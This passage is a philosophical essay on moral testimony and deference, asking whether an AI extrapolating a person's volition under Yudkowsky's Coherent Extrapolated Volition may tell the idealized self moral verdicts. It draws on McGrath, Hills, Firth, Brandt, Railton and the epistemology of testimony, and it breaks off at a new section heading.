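# Moral testimony and deference: whether an idealized self may simply be told what is good

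## What it means for an idealized self to know more

Moral testimony is a statement of a moral claim that a speaker offers as a reason to believe it. Someone who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend said so has deferred to the friend on a moral question. People routinely defer to each other about train times and tax law without objection, but many philosophers find it odd to defer about right and wrong. Over the past two decades or so, philosophers have written extensively about whether it is odd, and why.

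Some philosophers, and some people who think about what advanced AI should aim at, hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want after certain improvements, such as knowing more and thinking for longer. The improved version of the person is the idealized self, and its wants are the person's extrapolated volition. The idealized self obviously gets to learn facts about the world that the actual person lacks. It is much less clear whether an advisor may also tell it which actions are right, or whether it has to work that out from the reasons.

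### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applied the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred may be said to want box B.

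Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has not helped him much. Yudkowsky explains why in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, and will predictably wish he had picked the other one. He wanted whichever box held the diamond. And if he had known one plain fact, where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. This last explanation generalizes into a method of supplying what a person is missing and seeing what he then chooses.

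Yudkowsky suggests that the friend could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let Fred look inside. It hardly matters whether Fred takes the friend's word or looks for himself, because either way he forms the same true belief about the diamond, picks B, and is happy with what he gets. It may matter much more when Fred is missing a moral conclusion.

Yudkowsky's harder case already involves morality. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer, and Yudkowsky asks what Fred's volition implies for the code of a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that does well by humanity. Knowing a few more facts would not be enough for Fred to work this out. He would have to learn new skills, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. This would take years, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize the man he became. He calls this gap *distance*. It is short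 when the present person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium when agreement would take extended education and argument, and long when the present person would find the result incomprehensible.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should start out by acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes, so far as those wishes agree. Four phrases describe how we would be improved. If we "knew more", we would have the facts we now get wrong when we choose, as Fred does when he picks box A because he wrongly believes it holds the diamond. If we "thought faster", we would see better ways to get what we want. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. If we "were more the people we wished we were",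 Fred would no longer wish to murder Steve out of hatred, because he hopes to become less hateful and would then be horrified by the idea. If we "had grown up farther together", our views would have developed through living and arguing with other people rather than alone in a padded cell. A further clause gives weight to a person's own views about which of his desires should count.

A later treatment, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, from a website of explanatory articles, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade, so you bring that because you think she would want it if she could see the shelf. The article then divides the improvements to a single person into more true knowledge of "declarative facts" and expected outcomes, consideration of more arguments, and better knowledge (and to some degree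 control) of oneself. It also gives a looser summary, in which the standard is what we would want if we "knew everything the AI knew". Knowing everything the AI knows is not obviously the same as knowing the declarative facts.

If a superintelligent AI knows which actions are right, then giving an idealized self everything the AI knows would include telling it which actions are right. Whether a moral truth counts as a declarative fact is a separate question, and some theorists forbid giving an idealized self any evaluative facts.

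The first of the "previously asked questions" at the end of Yudkowsky's paper is how anyone would carry out the extrapolation. He answers that the AI would work from a detailed model of each individual mind and estimate what would happen if someone upgraded that mind, "inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year", and then checked your opinion after fifty years of growing up. He wants the result to be a question of simple fact, which the AI can estimate like any other.

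This answer fits two different accounts of how a moral opinion changes. In the first, the inserted knowledge is ordinary knowledge about diamonds or animals, and any new moral opinion comes out of the year of thinking. In the second, the moral opinion is one of the things inserted, and the year of thinking starts from there. Yudkowsky's example of knowing more is a question of plain fact, which suggests the first, more modest account, but the answer doesn't rule out the second. Inserting a belief is also not quite the same as telling someone something. If an advisor tells Fred that an action is wrong, Fred can ask how the advisor knows or dismiss the claim, but an inserted belief has no speaker for him to question.

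### Fred and the cows

Suppose Fred eats beef and has begun to wonder whether eating cows is wrong. He has an advisor, perhaps a superintelligent AI, that knows a great deal about cows and (grant this for the moment) about morality too. The advisor could give Fred:

- (a) facts about cows' minds, such as whether cows feel pain and fear;
- (b) the bare verdict that eating cows is wrong, and nothing else;
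- (c) the verdict with its reasons, for instance that eating cows is wrong because it makes them suffer for a meal Fred could easily do without.

The verdict is only a stipulation, and the example would work as well if the advisor said that eating cows is fine.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, opens her survey of the philosophical debate with almost the same case. Someone wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat and thinks of asking a friend. Hills writes that nobody disputes that it is fine to trust the friend about whether animals can suffer. It is also all right to take moral advice if one assesses it critically. But settling the moral question itself on the friend's word seems doubtful. So telling Fred the facts about cows looks harmless, and so does telling him the verdict with its reasons, at least if he checks whether the reasons support it. If he accepts both without checking,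 he is not much better off than if he had heard the verdict alone, which is the problematic case.

The facts may not settle moral questions. Fred could learn everything about the pain of cows and still not know what to think about eating them.

### Pure and impure deference

Fred would then be in the position that interests Sarah McGrath, the Princeton philosopher who wrote *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, she distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. A student who believes a history professor about which of the Nazis was the worst accepts a moral claim on the professor's word, but only because the professor knows more about who did what. McGrath calls this impure moral deference. In her example of pure moral deference, two people share all the information about factory farming, but one of them still can't decide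 whether it is wrong to use animals for food and comes to believe that it is wrong because the other says so. This person treats the other as better at moral judgement as such. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) makes the same distinction.

Hills uses "pure" in a different sense. She calls moral testimony pure when the speaker gives no reasons for it. The professor's remark about the worst Nazi could be pure in this sense, but the student's deference is still impure. The case of Melanie in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* is pure in both senses. She asks her friend Maggie for her position on vegetarianism, without asking for any arguments, and adopts it, although Melanie already has every relevant non-moral fact that Maggie has.

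The difference matters for Fred because a superintelligent advisor will know far more than he does about cows, farming, and what follows from what. If it tells him only its verdict and he believes it, much of his trust may rest on its greater knowledge, like the student's trust in the professor. His deference is pure only when he already has the facts and the advisor still has something to add.

McGrath's best example of why pure deference seems strange involves a married couple. A man looks at the evidence about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine. His wife says that it is immoral, so he gives it up, and when people ask why he is a vegetarian, he says that his wife told him eating meat was wrong. Nobody would find it strange if he turned left at a junction because his wife has the better sense of direction. McGrath also gives cases of moral deference that seem ordinary. Someone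 in a quarrel may ask a passing stranger who is being unfair, because a personal stake makes it hard to judge clearly, and an exhausted person may let someone else judge.

Suppose the wife is right about meat, and reliably right about such things. McGrath thinks that the husband can come to know from her that eating meat is wrong, and Hills finds the arguments against this unconvincing. But the husband doesn't understand why it is wrong. He could not explain it to a dinner guest, or work out for himself what to think about eating oysters. Moral understanding means grasping why a moral claim is true well enough to explain it and to judge related cases for oneself. On Hills's account, it consists of abilities that people mostly acquire through practice.

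Philosophers who think something is wrong with pure moral deference are called pessimists. Fileva separates two versions of the view. On the epistemic version, we can't rely on other people's moral testimony because there are no moral experts, or because we don't know who they are. On the moral version, which she thinks is both more common and more plausible, we could gain moral knowledge this way but shouldn't. Optimists, among whom Fileva counts Sliwa, Zagzebski and Enoch, reply that deferring can be entirely proper and sometimes advisable. Enoch argues that when the stakes are high, as when deciding whether a war is just, getting the answer right may matter more than reaching it oneself.

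Optimists and pessimists about moral deference disagree less than those labels suggest. Fileva defends only a presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can defeat. She points out that it is fine to let a friend work out the tip just because it's convenient, but not to let the friend settle a moral question for that reason. Hills, a leading pessimist, grants that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. McGrath, whom others count as a pessimist, has called the whole division a wrong turn. She thinks everyone should accept that one ought to defer in many situations, and says she only wanted to know why deferring feels so odd.

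There is still no agreed explanation of why pure moral deference seems odd. McGrath (2026) sets out the current explanations in a talk abstract, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*. Sliwa blames badly chosen examples. Williamson, in work from 2025, attributes the oddness to a parochial preference for autonomy. McGrath defends her own explanation, that someone who defers in this way cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and tests it on cases of artificial moral advisors.

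### The living Fred and the idealized Fred

One question is whether Fred may take an advisor's word that eating cows is wrong. Another is whether an AI that is extrapolating Fred's volition may give its model of Fred that verdict before looking at what the model wants. The two are easy to confuse because both involve Fred, an advisor and the same claim about cows. The philosophical debate is about the first question. Hills's survey deals with virtue, character and whether people act for the right reasons, and Fileva looks at the believer's place in a moral community. Neither discusses a model of a person that exists only so that someone can find out what the person would want.

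Yudkowsky writes that if the living Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should treat the matter as settled, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for other people's own good. He also doesn't think people should defer to the CEV itself. He says that he would be under no obligation to move his opinions towards it, and that people should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day ask their volition a question and be told that asking their volition is the only way they know to answer questions.

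That last worry carries over, at least in part. An extrapolation needs a way of reaching moral opinions that Fred already has, so that it can run that method for longer and on better information. If Fred's only method is to ask the advisor, running it for longer just produces more of the advisor's opinions. Yudkowsky's reply to a question about wisdom suggests something similar. An AI can learn what counts as "wiser" for Fred only from Fred's own judgement of wisdom, and the extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self". This might still leave room for the advisor's verdicts, since Fred may already regard the advisor as wiser than he is and would want its verdicts to count.

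Other considerations apply less well to an idealized self. McGrath's unremarkable cases of deference all involve someone who lacks information, has a stake in the matter, or is too tired to think. A thorough extrapolation removes these handicaps, since the idealized Fred has the facts, has had his year to think, and is more the person he wished he were. So if he defers, it will be pure deference, the kind that pessimists object to. An argument that the living Fred should defer because he is ignorant or biased has little bearing on the idealized Fred, unless the extrapolation stops early.

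Some pessimist arguments also weaken. The worry that a habit of deferring will make Fred a worse man over the years has less force for the idealized Fred, who has no life to lead outside the calculation. Yudkowsky's fifty years of growing up make this less clear-cut, though.

The purpose also differs. When the advisor speaks to the living Fred, the advice succeeds if he ends up with a true belief and stops doing something wrong. The extrapolation is meant to find out what Fred would want. If the AI inserts the belief that eating cows is wrong, and the idealized Fred then wants people to stop eating them, it is hard to say how much of that want is Fred's own, even if the belief is true.

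## Whether value judgements can be among the facts supplied

Philosophers were describing idealized people long before Yudkowsky wrote about Fred, and had to decide what such people should know. Three well-known versions, by Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, give the idealized person a great many facts but no evaluative claims (claims that something is good, bad, right or wrong). Under these accounts, Fred could learn everything about cows' minds, but nobody would tell him that eating cows is wrong. The main reason for withholding evaluative claims is logical, and it is a good reason if the aim is to define "good" or "right" but a much weaker one if the aim is to run a procedure such as CEV.

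### Firth, Brandt and Railton

Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) is the usual starting point. As Ben-Moshe summarizes it in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to call an act right or wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way under particular conditions. The ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact, has unlimited powers of perception, has no stake in the matter, stays calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth thought that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Unlike God, the observer doesn't start out knowing which acts are right, but considers each act with all the other facts in view and reacts to it. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that on such a theory acts are right because ideal observers approve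 of them, so the observers don't detect a rightness that was already there.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed that we could say everything we need to say about the good by talking about which desires are rational, which he wanted to be something a psychologist could test. A desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a test in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, reports that Brandt excluded from this process other people's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because he thought any of these could bring in outside values along with the facts.

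If an AI told Fred that eating cows is wrong and he believed it on trust, that would break two of these rules, because "wrong" is evaluative language and Fred would be relying on the AI's prestige. Sennett also mentions two requirements behind Brandt's approach, which the philosopher Norman Daniels named. The empiricist constraint is that justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone. The disalienation constraint is that a moral code must appeal to desires the person has, or would have if rational. The second resembles the worry that a want produced by an inserted verdict may not be Fred's own.

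Brandt also limits which facts may be supplied. Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) describes the person in Brandt's therapy as drawing on what the science of the day accepts, publicly accessible evidence and logic. For this sort of reason, Rosati (1995) says that Brandt's theory is not quite a full-information account. So if the AI had discovered something new about cow brains but hadn't made its evidence public, Brandt's Fred wouldn't learn even that.

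Velleman objects to the instruction to represent the facts vividly, because the same facts can be represented in different ways, and these may leave a person with different desires. Suppose Fred needs to take in the fact that cows suffer when they are slaughtered. He could watch a film of it, read a table of stress hormone levels, or hear a farmer describe it. He might give up beef after the film but keep eating it after the table. Someone has to choose between these presentations, and it's hard to see how to do so without a view about how much the suffering ought to move him. If Velleman is right, banning evaluative sentences doesn't keep evaluation out of the process, because an advisor who shows Fred the film has already gone some way towards telling him what to think. Loeb (1995) also criticizes Brandt over the manner of presentation, arguing that Brandt's theory doesn't do justice to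 the thought that informed desires are better ones.

Sennett has a different complaint, that Brandt's theory considers only how a person's desires respond to the facts and has no standard for how they should respond. An alcoholic may know perfectly well that drinking has cost him his family, his job and his friends, and still want to drink. If no amount of vivid reflection removes the craving, the theory counts it as rational. Brandt accepted this sort of result, and Sennett thinks he was wrong to. Adding an advisor's verdict to the facts wouldn't do much to fix this, because the alcoholic probably agrees already that he should stop.

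Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, distinguishes an actual person, A, from an idealized version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full factual information. Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes the passage, in which A+ has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself". Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, restates the rule before criticizing it: something is good for A if A+ wants A to desire it. What A+ wants for himself does not determine what is good for A, because A+ has different needs. For instance, A+ has no use for a map of the city but would want A to carry one.

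In Railton's theory, the idealized self (A+) advises the actual person (A), who may learn from A+ what is good for him. The restriction on value judgements applies only to what A+ learns before giving this advice. The theory therefore allows verdicts about what is good, and even depends on A+ being able to give one.

### Why the definition would use itself

Leaving aside Railton's refinement, suppose that "good for Fred" means "what Fred would want if he were fully informed", and that full information covers every truth, including truths about what is good. Is it good for Fred to give up beef?

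1. By the definition, giving up beef is good for Fred if the fully informed Fred would want it.
2. What the fully informed Fred would want depends on what information he has.
3. If it is true that giving up beef is good for Fred, then that is part of his information. If it is false, then his information includes that it is false.
4. So before we can work out what he would want, we need to know whether giving up beef is good for Fred, which is what we were trying to find out.

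Firth's restriction breaks the circle at step 3. If we give the idealized Fred only non-ethical facts, we can list them without knowing what is good for him, and then ask what he would want.

The circularity is harmless if the evaluative information makes no difference to what Fred wants. We could then omit that information and still work out the rest, so there would be no reason to supply it.

On some theories, the responses of people under certain conditions make things right. Ben-Moshe argues that the conditions can't be that these people get the right results, "on pain of circularity". The same goes for their advisors, so these theories can't be repaired by saying that the idealized Fred hears moral claims only from advisors who are right about morality.

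The verdict can also be supplied less obviously, as a prediction of what the idealized person will want. If "good for Fred" means "what the fully informed Fred would want", then the fact that he would want to give up beef is the fact that giving it up is good for him. Yet this looks like an ordinary psychological fact, which an observer who knows every non-ethical fact might be expected to know. Likewise, the A+ of Railton's theory, who has complete knowledge of himself, might be expected to know what he will advise. So besides removing sentences that contain "good" or "wrong", the theorist must either remove predictions of what the idealized person will conclude or count them as evaluative. Brandt's narrower list mostly avoids the problem, since today's science can't predict what Fred would want after ideal reflection.

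Michael Smith, a Princeton philosopher, has defended a related theory for thirty years, on which something is desirable if we would desire it once our beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he says that his original defense of the view failed, but he gives a new argument for a similar view. His account requires a person's beliefs to reflect "neither ignorance nor error". He applies this requirement to beliefs about the means to our ends, and argues that nothing in it goes beyond the natural facts. If it covered beliefs about what is desirable, the account would be circular in the same way.

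Other philosophers accept some circularity. Ben-Moshe mentions John McDowell and David Wiggins, for whom moral facts depend on *warranted* responses. "Warranted" is itself a normative word, so this theory couldn't explain rightness to someone with no normative concepts. It may still correctly describe how rightness relates to our responses, and anyone content with that has less reason to withhold evaluative facts from the idealized self.

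### A procedure can take a verdict as input

An AI carrying out CEV could first form an opinion about eating cows by whatever method it has, then insert that opinion in its model of Fred, let the model think for a year, and record what the model wants. This procedure might be bad, but it isn't circular, because no step depends on the result of a later one.

Kawall makes a similar distinction in defense of ideal observer theories. Critics object that ordinary people can't take up the standpoint of someone who knows everything, and he replies that these theories are accounts of what rightness is and that nobody has to use them to make decisions. CEV, by contrast, is a method. Yudkowsky wants it to be "well-defined in an engineering sense", but he doesn't think its output must be right, and he says that a CEV has no moral authority.

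His view of an individual's volition is closer to a definition. At one point he writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". If that is what he means by "right", then knowing more can't include knowing the right answer, or the definition would again be circular.

Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem in his reply about wisdom, and invented the word "flongy" to illustrate it. We can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because we don't yet know what would make you flongier. But we can ask how you would define "wisdom" if you knew more and thought faster. We can then ask how that wiser person would define it, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. He allows this repetition but forbids any in which the first step needs the result of the last.

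CEV allows many influences that Brandt's therapy excludes. Yudkowsky says it passes through "argument about morality, and human emotion, and the memes we argue together". An idealized Fred who has grown up farther together with other people will have heard some neighbors say that eating cows is wrong and others say that it's fine. He'll probably have believed some of them because he admired them. If CEV allows that, it already includes some moral testimony.

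The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, whose account Ben-Moshe develops, offers a precedent for this. People learn to judge themselves by noticing how others approve and disapprove of them. They later realize that some of these judges are misinformed or have a personal stake, and imagine a spectator who is neither. So the idealized judge is built partly from other people's evaluations, and correction comes afterwards. An important difference between the neighbors and an AI that inserts a verdict is that CEV extrapolates the neighbors too, so they may change their minds about cows while Fred is changing his. The AI's verdict would come from outside and stay the same throughout.

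### Where the advisor gets its verdict

So an AI could include a value judgement among the facts it supplies without making a logical mistake, provided it has one. Where it would get that judgement depends on what moral facts are.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone would conclude or want. If it's true, the AI may know that eating cows is wrong in much the way it knows how cows digest grass, and telling the idealized Fred so would give him information. But then simulating him for a year seems a waste of time, because the AI would already have the answer.

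A realist can still find a use for the extrapolation. People's considered responses might be evidence of the moral facts without being what makes them facts, a possibility that Ben-Moshe leaves open. The AI could then use the idealized Fred to check its own moral opinion. If he starts from ordinary facts, thinks for a long time and comes to agree that eating cows is wrong, that is some support for the AI's opinion, but not if the AI told him so at the start and he believed it. So on realism the extrapolation is most useful when the AI doesn't tell the idealized person the verdict.

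Yudkowsky also has a moral reason not to insert verdicts, and it would apply even if realism were true. A questioner worried that CEV might override individual rights if most of humanity's extrapolated wishes opposed those rights. Yudkowsky answered that if he wrote a bill of rights into the AI at the start, he would be taking over the world, and that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". He thinks that if some moral argument would convince any open-minded person, the extrapolation will find it anyway.

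On a response-dependent view, moral facts consist in what a suitably idealized person would want or judge. Yudkowsky seems to assume something like this about individual rights when he says that a Friendly AI (FAI) has to ask the person who perceives the right, because "it isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". If the response-dependent view is right, the AI has no verdict to report until the extrapolation has produced one. Telling the idealized Fred that eating cows is wrong would mean telling him the result of a process he is still going through.

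The AI might not have to run the whole extrapolation to know how it would come out. Kawall points out that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate, and that we can be fairly sure an ideal observer would condemn an act of torture. A very capable AI could presumably predict the idealized Fred's view of many acts before simulating his fifty years of growing up. But it should predict what Fred would conclude without hearing the prediction, because if he relies partly on the prediction, there may be no single outcome to predict.

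The AI might also tell Fred what other idealized people have concluded. This would be informative on Firth's theory, where any ideal observer's verdict counts, and on Michael Smith's, where something is desirable only if everyone with suitably criticized beliefs and desires would converge on desiring it. Fred could learn that his wife's idealized self, and a thousand others, had decided against eating cows, which would be good evidence about what he would decide. But they can't all decide this way, because someone has to reach a view without being told. And if they agree because the same AI told them all what to conclude, their agreement isn't the convergence Smith had in mind.

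Both alternatives assume that a moral claim states a fact. Expressivists, who think that it expresses an attitude, would describe the choice differently.

### What Yudkowsky says about asking

Two of Yudkowsky's remarks seem to be in tension. One is his 2004 warning that we "cannot ask our volitions for an answer" if we know no other way of answering. He was explaining that he wants CEV to extrapolate the process by which he chips away at moral questions.

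A later article about his theory on LessWrong, a community website about rationality and AI, is more favourable to asking what is right. On the theory, "right" refers to the result of a complicated logical function that we would get by extrapolating a person's present way of making decisions. The function has a result whether or not anyone works it out. We can't work it out ourselves, but an AI could approximate it. According to the article, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy artificial general intelligence tells you that, after thinking for a while, you wouldn't want to eat cows, you have gained "veridical information about ...".

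The AGI in this example tells you what you would want. To conclude that eating cows is wrong, you also need to accept the theory that rightness is whatever your extrapolation would arrive at. Someone who rejects the theory could believe everything the AGI says and conclude only that he is the kind of person who would give up beef. According to the article, people are likely to need a lot of thought before they accept the theory.

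The two remarks are compatible if the AGI makes its report after an extrapolation that didn't include the report. Your present mind already has some way of thinking about cows, the AGI works out where that thinking would lead, and you hear the result. The trouble Yudkowsky warned about arises when the extrapolation includes the report.

### What Fred concludes after hearing the report

A toy model makes the difference clearer. It is not from the literature.

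Let *v* be a report about eating cows, either "wrong" or "not wrong", and let *f(v)* be what the idealized Fred concludes after hearing *v* and thinking it over. A report *comes true* if Fred then agrees with it, so that *f(v) = v*. Since there are two possible reports and two possible conclusions, there are four possible functions *f*.

| The idealized Fred | Concludes after hearing "wrong" | Concludes after hearing "not wrong" | Reports that come true |
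|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | wrong | not wrong | both |
| Reasons independently, and decides against eating cows | wrong | wrong | only "wrong" |
| Reasons independently, and decides in favor | not wrong | not wrong | only "not wrong" |
| Contrarian | not wrong | wrong | neither |

The circular definition of "good" amounts to the rule that a report is correct if it comes true. If Fred always defers, the report that eating cows is wrong and the report that it isn't are both correct, so the rule doesn't settle the question. If he is a contrarian, neither is correct. The rule gives one answer only if he reasons independently, and he would have reached that answer without the report.

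On a response-dependent view, an AI that tells a deferential Fred what is good during his extrapolation can't be mistaken, because he will agree with whatever it says and his agreement is supposed to make it true. But then the AI is deciding the question for him rather than reporting the answer. On moral realism, Fred agrees just as readily, but the report may be false, and his agreement is no reason to think it true.

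Reports to the living Fred are different. Suppose the AI extrapolates him without telling the model of him anything about the verdict, finds that he would conclude that eating cows is wrong, and then tells the living Fred so. Even if he believes it completely, the opposite report would not also have been true, because what he would have concluded without a report doesn't depend on how he responds to one. So he can defer and still learn something, which is why the AGI in the LessWrong example can give true information.

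This holds only if the extrapolation starts from Fred as he was before he heard the report. Suppose the AI mistakenly tells him that eating cows is fine, and he believes it and lives accordingly. If the AI extrapolates him again a year later, starting from who he is then, it will find that he would approve of eating cows. The original mistake will look like a correct prediction, so repeating the extrapolation won't expose it. The LessWrong article guards against a similar case by tying what is right to the person's mind at a particular moment, so a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right. Yudkowsky raised a related problem for CEV in 2004. Its output would be a major influence on the future it predicts, and he was still thinking about how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

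Real people are rarely pure types, but someone can easily become one. Suppose the idealized Fred has thought for himself and is 70% confident that eating cows is wrong, and then the AI tells him it isn't. If he thinks the AI gets such questions right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers his confidence to about 21%, and he changes his mind. If he thinks it is right only 60% of the time, his confidence falls to about 61%, and he keeps his view. He will accept the AI's answer, whichever it gives, if he thinks the AI is right more than 70% of the time, and believe the opposite if he thinks it is right less than 30% of the time. So the idealized Fred behaves like the first row of the table whenever he regards the AI as the better judge, as he probably would if it were superintelligent.

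Yudkowsky's term *muddled* fits the contrarian. It describes a volition that contradicts itself, such as that of a person who wouldn't want a banana if he got one tomorrow, but would complain that he wanted one if he didn't. The AI should give such wishes less weight. The deferential Fred is harder to classify. His conclusion could go either way, but the AI can predict it, because it depends on what the AI decides to tell him. His case therefore doesn't quite fit what Yudkowsky calls *spread*, where the outcome of the extrapolation is unpredictable and the AI should leave the options open.

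Repeating the process, as Yudkowsky suggested for wisdom, helps a little. The AI first lets Fred reach a conclusion without any report. Then it reports that conclusion to him, lets him think again, and repeats this until his conclusion stops changing. The deferential Fred now settles on the answer he started with, so the reports have added nothing, while the contrarian Fred never settles.

The problem gets worse when the AI extrapolates billions of people, because CEV acts where their wishes agree. Yudkowsky expects people to agree more if they know more, since many of their disagreements come from different guesses about simple facts. But if most idealized people think the AI is a better judge of morality than they are, it can produce agreement on any moral question by telling all of them the same thing. The agreement will be equally strong whether it tells them that eating cows is wrong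 or that it's fine. Yudkowsky says the AI must not force people's wishes to cohere by computing something other than what humanity wants, but giving everyone the same verdict seems to do that.

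## How being told could give moral knowledge

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or next week's trains comes from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a survey of how such learning works, gives an example close to Fred's. A friend's word is clearly a good enough reason to believe that the taco truck is open. It is much less clear that her word is a good enough reason to believe that eating the truck's carne asada is wrong, or that the mural on its side is beautiful. If moral claims are different, a hearer should need something different to learn them from a speaker.

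### Learning about ordinary things

Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that you may believe what someone tells you only if you have no good grounds for doubting it and have positive reasons, not based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. They are called reductionists because they think learning from testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, you hear your friend say that he has a new puppy, you remember that he usually tells the truth about such things, and you infer that he has a puppy.

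Global reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tend to say true things, which is hard to get. To check what Alice says you may have to ask Bill, and to check what Bill says you may have to ask Carly, and then Alice again or somebody else. People's reliability also varies with the subject, since your friends may know what music they like but be unreliable about politics. Local reductionists therefore ask only for evidence about this speaker on this occasion, which is often easy to get. If a friend tells you she has a puppy, you can go to her house and look. But a three-year-old seems to learn from her parents without having checked their record. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel also seems entitled to believe the answer, although he knows almost nothing about the stranger.

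Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think you may believe what people tell you unless you have a reason for doubt, or ought to have one given your evidence. Their critics say that this permits gullibility. Suppose aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten several of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it. Some philosophers combine the two views, for instance by requiring adults, but not small children, to have evidence about the speaker.

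### Changing the subject to right and wrong

Suppose the advisor tells Fred that eating cows is wrong and gives no reasons. A local reductionist will ask whether Fred has grounds, apart from other people's say-so, for thinking the advisor reliable about such things. A non-reductionist will ask whether Fred has any reason for doubt. Neither requirement refers to the subject of the claim, so it seems Fred could meet either one on a moral question as well as on a question about trains.

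In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) defends the No Difference Thesis, which holds that, in principle, moral testimony passes on warrant (roughly, whatever makes a belief well founded) in the same way as other testimony. McShane's main argument is that all the major accounts of testimony, reductionist and non-reductionist, support the thesis, so anyone who thinks morality is an exception owes an argument. McShane then considers five pessimist attempts to give one and rejects them all.

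Hills surveys several arguments of this sort. One is that there is no moral knowledge for a speaker to pass on. She replies that a speaker might still pass on true beliefs, or better justified ones. Besides, someone who thought there was no moral truth or justification ought to stop making moral judgements, whereas people who refuse moral testimony usually do so because they want to make up their own minds.

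Another argument is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which nobody learns from a description. Hills agrees that knowing how to be kind without being patronising is partly a skill. But "you should be kind and not patronising" is an ordinary proposition, and one person can tell it to another. She also considers the idea that you can't understand a moral claim unless you know the reasons for it, and finds it implausible, because you can understand someone who says "that remark was unkind" without knowing what was unkind about it. (Understanding the sentence is much less than moral understanding, which does need the reasons.)

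The lack of recognized moral experts and the amount of disagreement about morality are more serious obstacles. Hills answers that Fred only needs someone who is right about this moral question, not about all of them. She also points out that disagreement counts against the hearer's own judgement as much as the speaker's. If Fred refuses to believe the advisor because thoughtful people disagree about cows, he should be equally wary of whatever he concludes after his year of thinking.

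The No Difference Thesis denies only a difference in principle between moral and non-moral testimony, so the difference in practice can still be large. Fred can check what he is told about a puppy by looking at it, but he can't check that way whether eating cows is wrong. Someone who accepts the thesis can therefore still think that hearers rarely get moral knowledge from testimony, because they rarely have good enough evidence about the speaker. I take this to be an ordinary shortage of evidence, which a very good advisor might one day fix.

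### Knowledge that a person may not use

Someone could accept all this and remain a pessimist. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Hopkins distinguished two forms of pessimism. On the Unavailability view, moral testimony never makes knowledge available to the hearer. On an Unusability view it can, but some further norm forbids the hearer to use it. The hearer is then roughly like a juror who hears a reliable report outside the courtroom. The report may be excellent evidence, but she is not allowed to base her verdict on it.

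Hopkins rejects five versions of the Unavailability view and argues that any other version would fail too. He thinks pessimists do better to appeal to a requirement that each of us grasp for ourselves the moral reasons behind a moral view. A bare verdict can't meet that requirement, whichever theory of testimony is correct. He claims only that this is the most plausible form of pessimism, not that pessimism is true. Hills reports that Hopkins regards the requirement as a moral one, which puts it close to the moral version of pessimism that Fileva prefers.

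The choice between these views affects how to read "knew more" in Yudkowsky's proposal. If the Unavailability view is right, hearing a verdict adds nothing to Fred's moral knowledge, so an AI working out what he would want if he knew more has no reason to tell him. If an Unusability view is right, Fred could know more by hearing the verdict, and the objection to telling him has to come from the norm. The norm applies to people who are making up their minds, as the idealized Fred is. If he is also more the person he wished he were, he may well follow it, listening to the advisor but suspending judgement until he had found the reasons himself.

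The AI could bypass Fred's scruples by inserting the belief, but it is doubtful that he would then know anything new. He would find himself thinking that eating cows is wrong, but no one would have told him so, and neither the reductionist nor the non-reductionist account of testimony would apply. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and they might count this one as justified. Anyone who thinks "knew more" requires more than that has a reason to have the AI tell Fred and let him decide whether to believe it.

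### Peter and the housing cooperative

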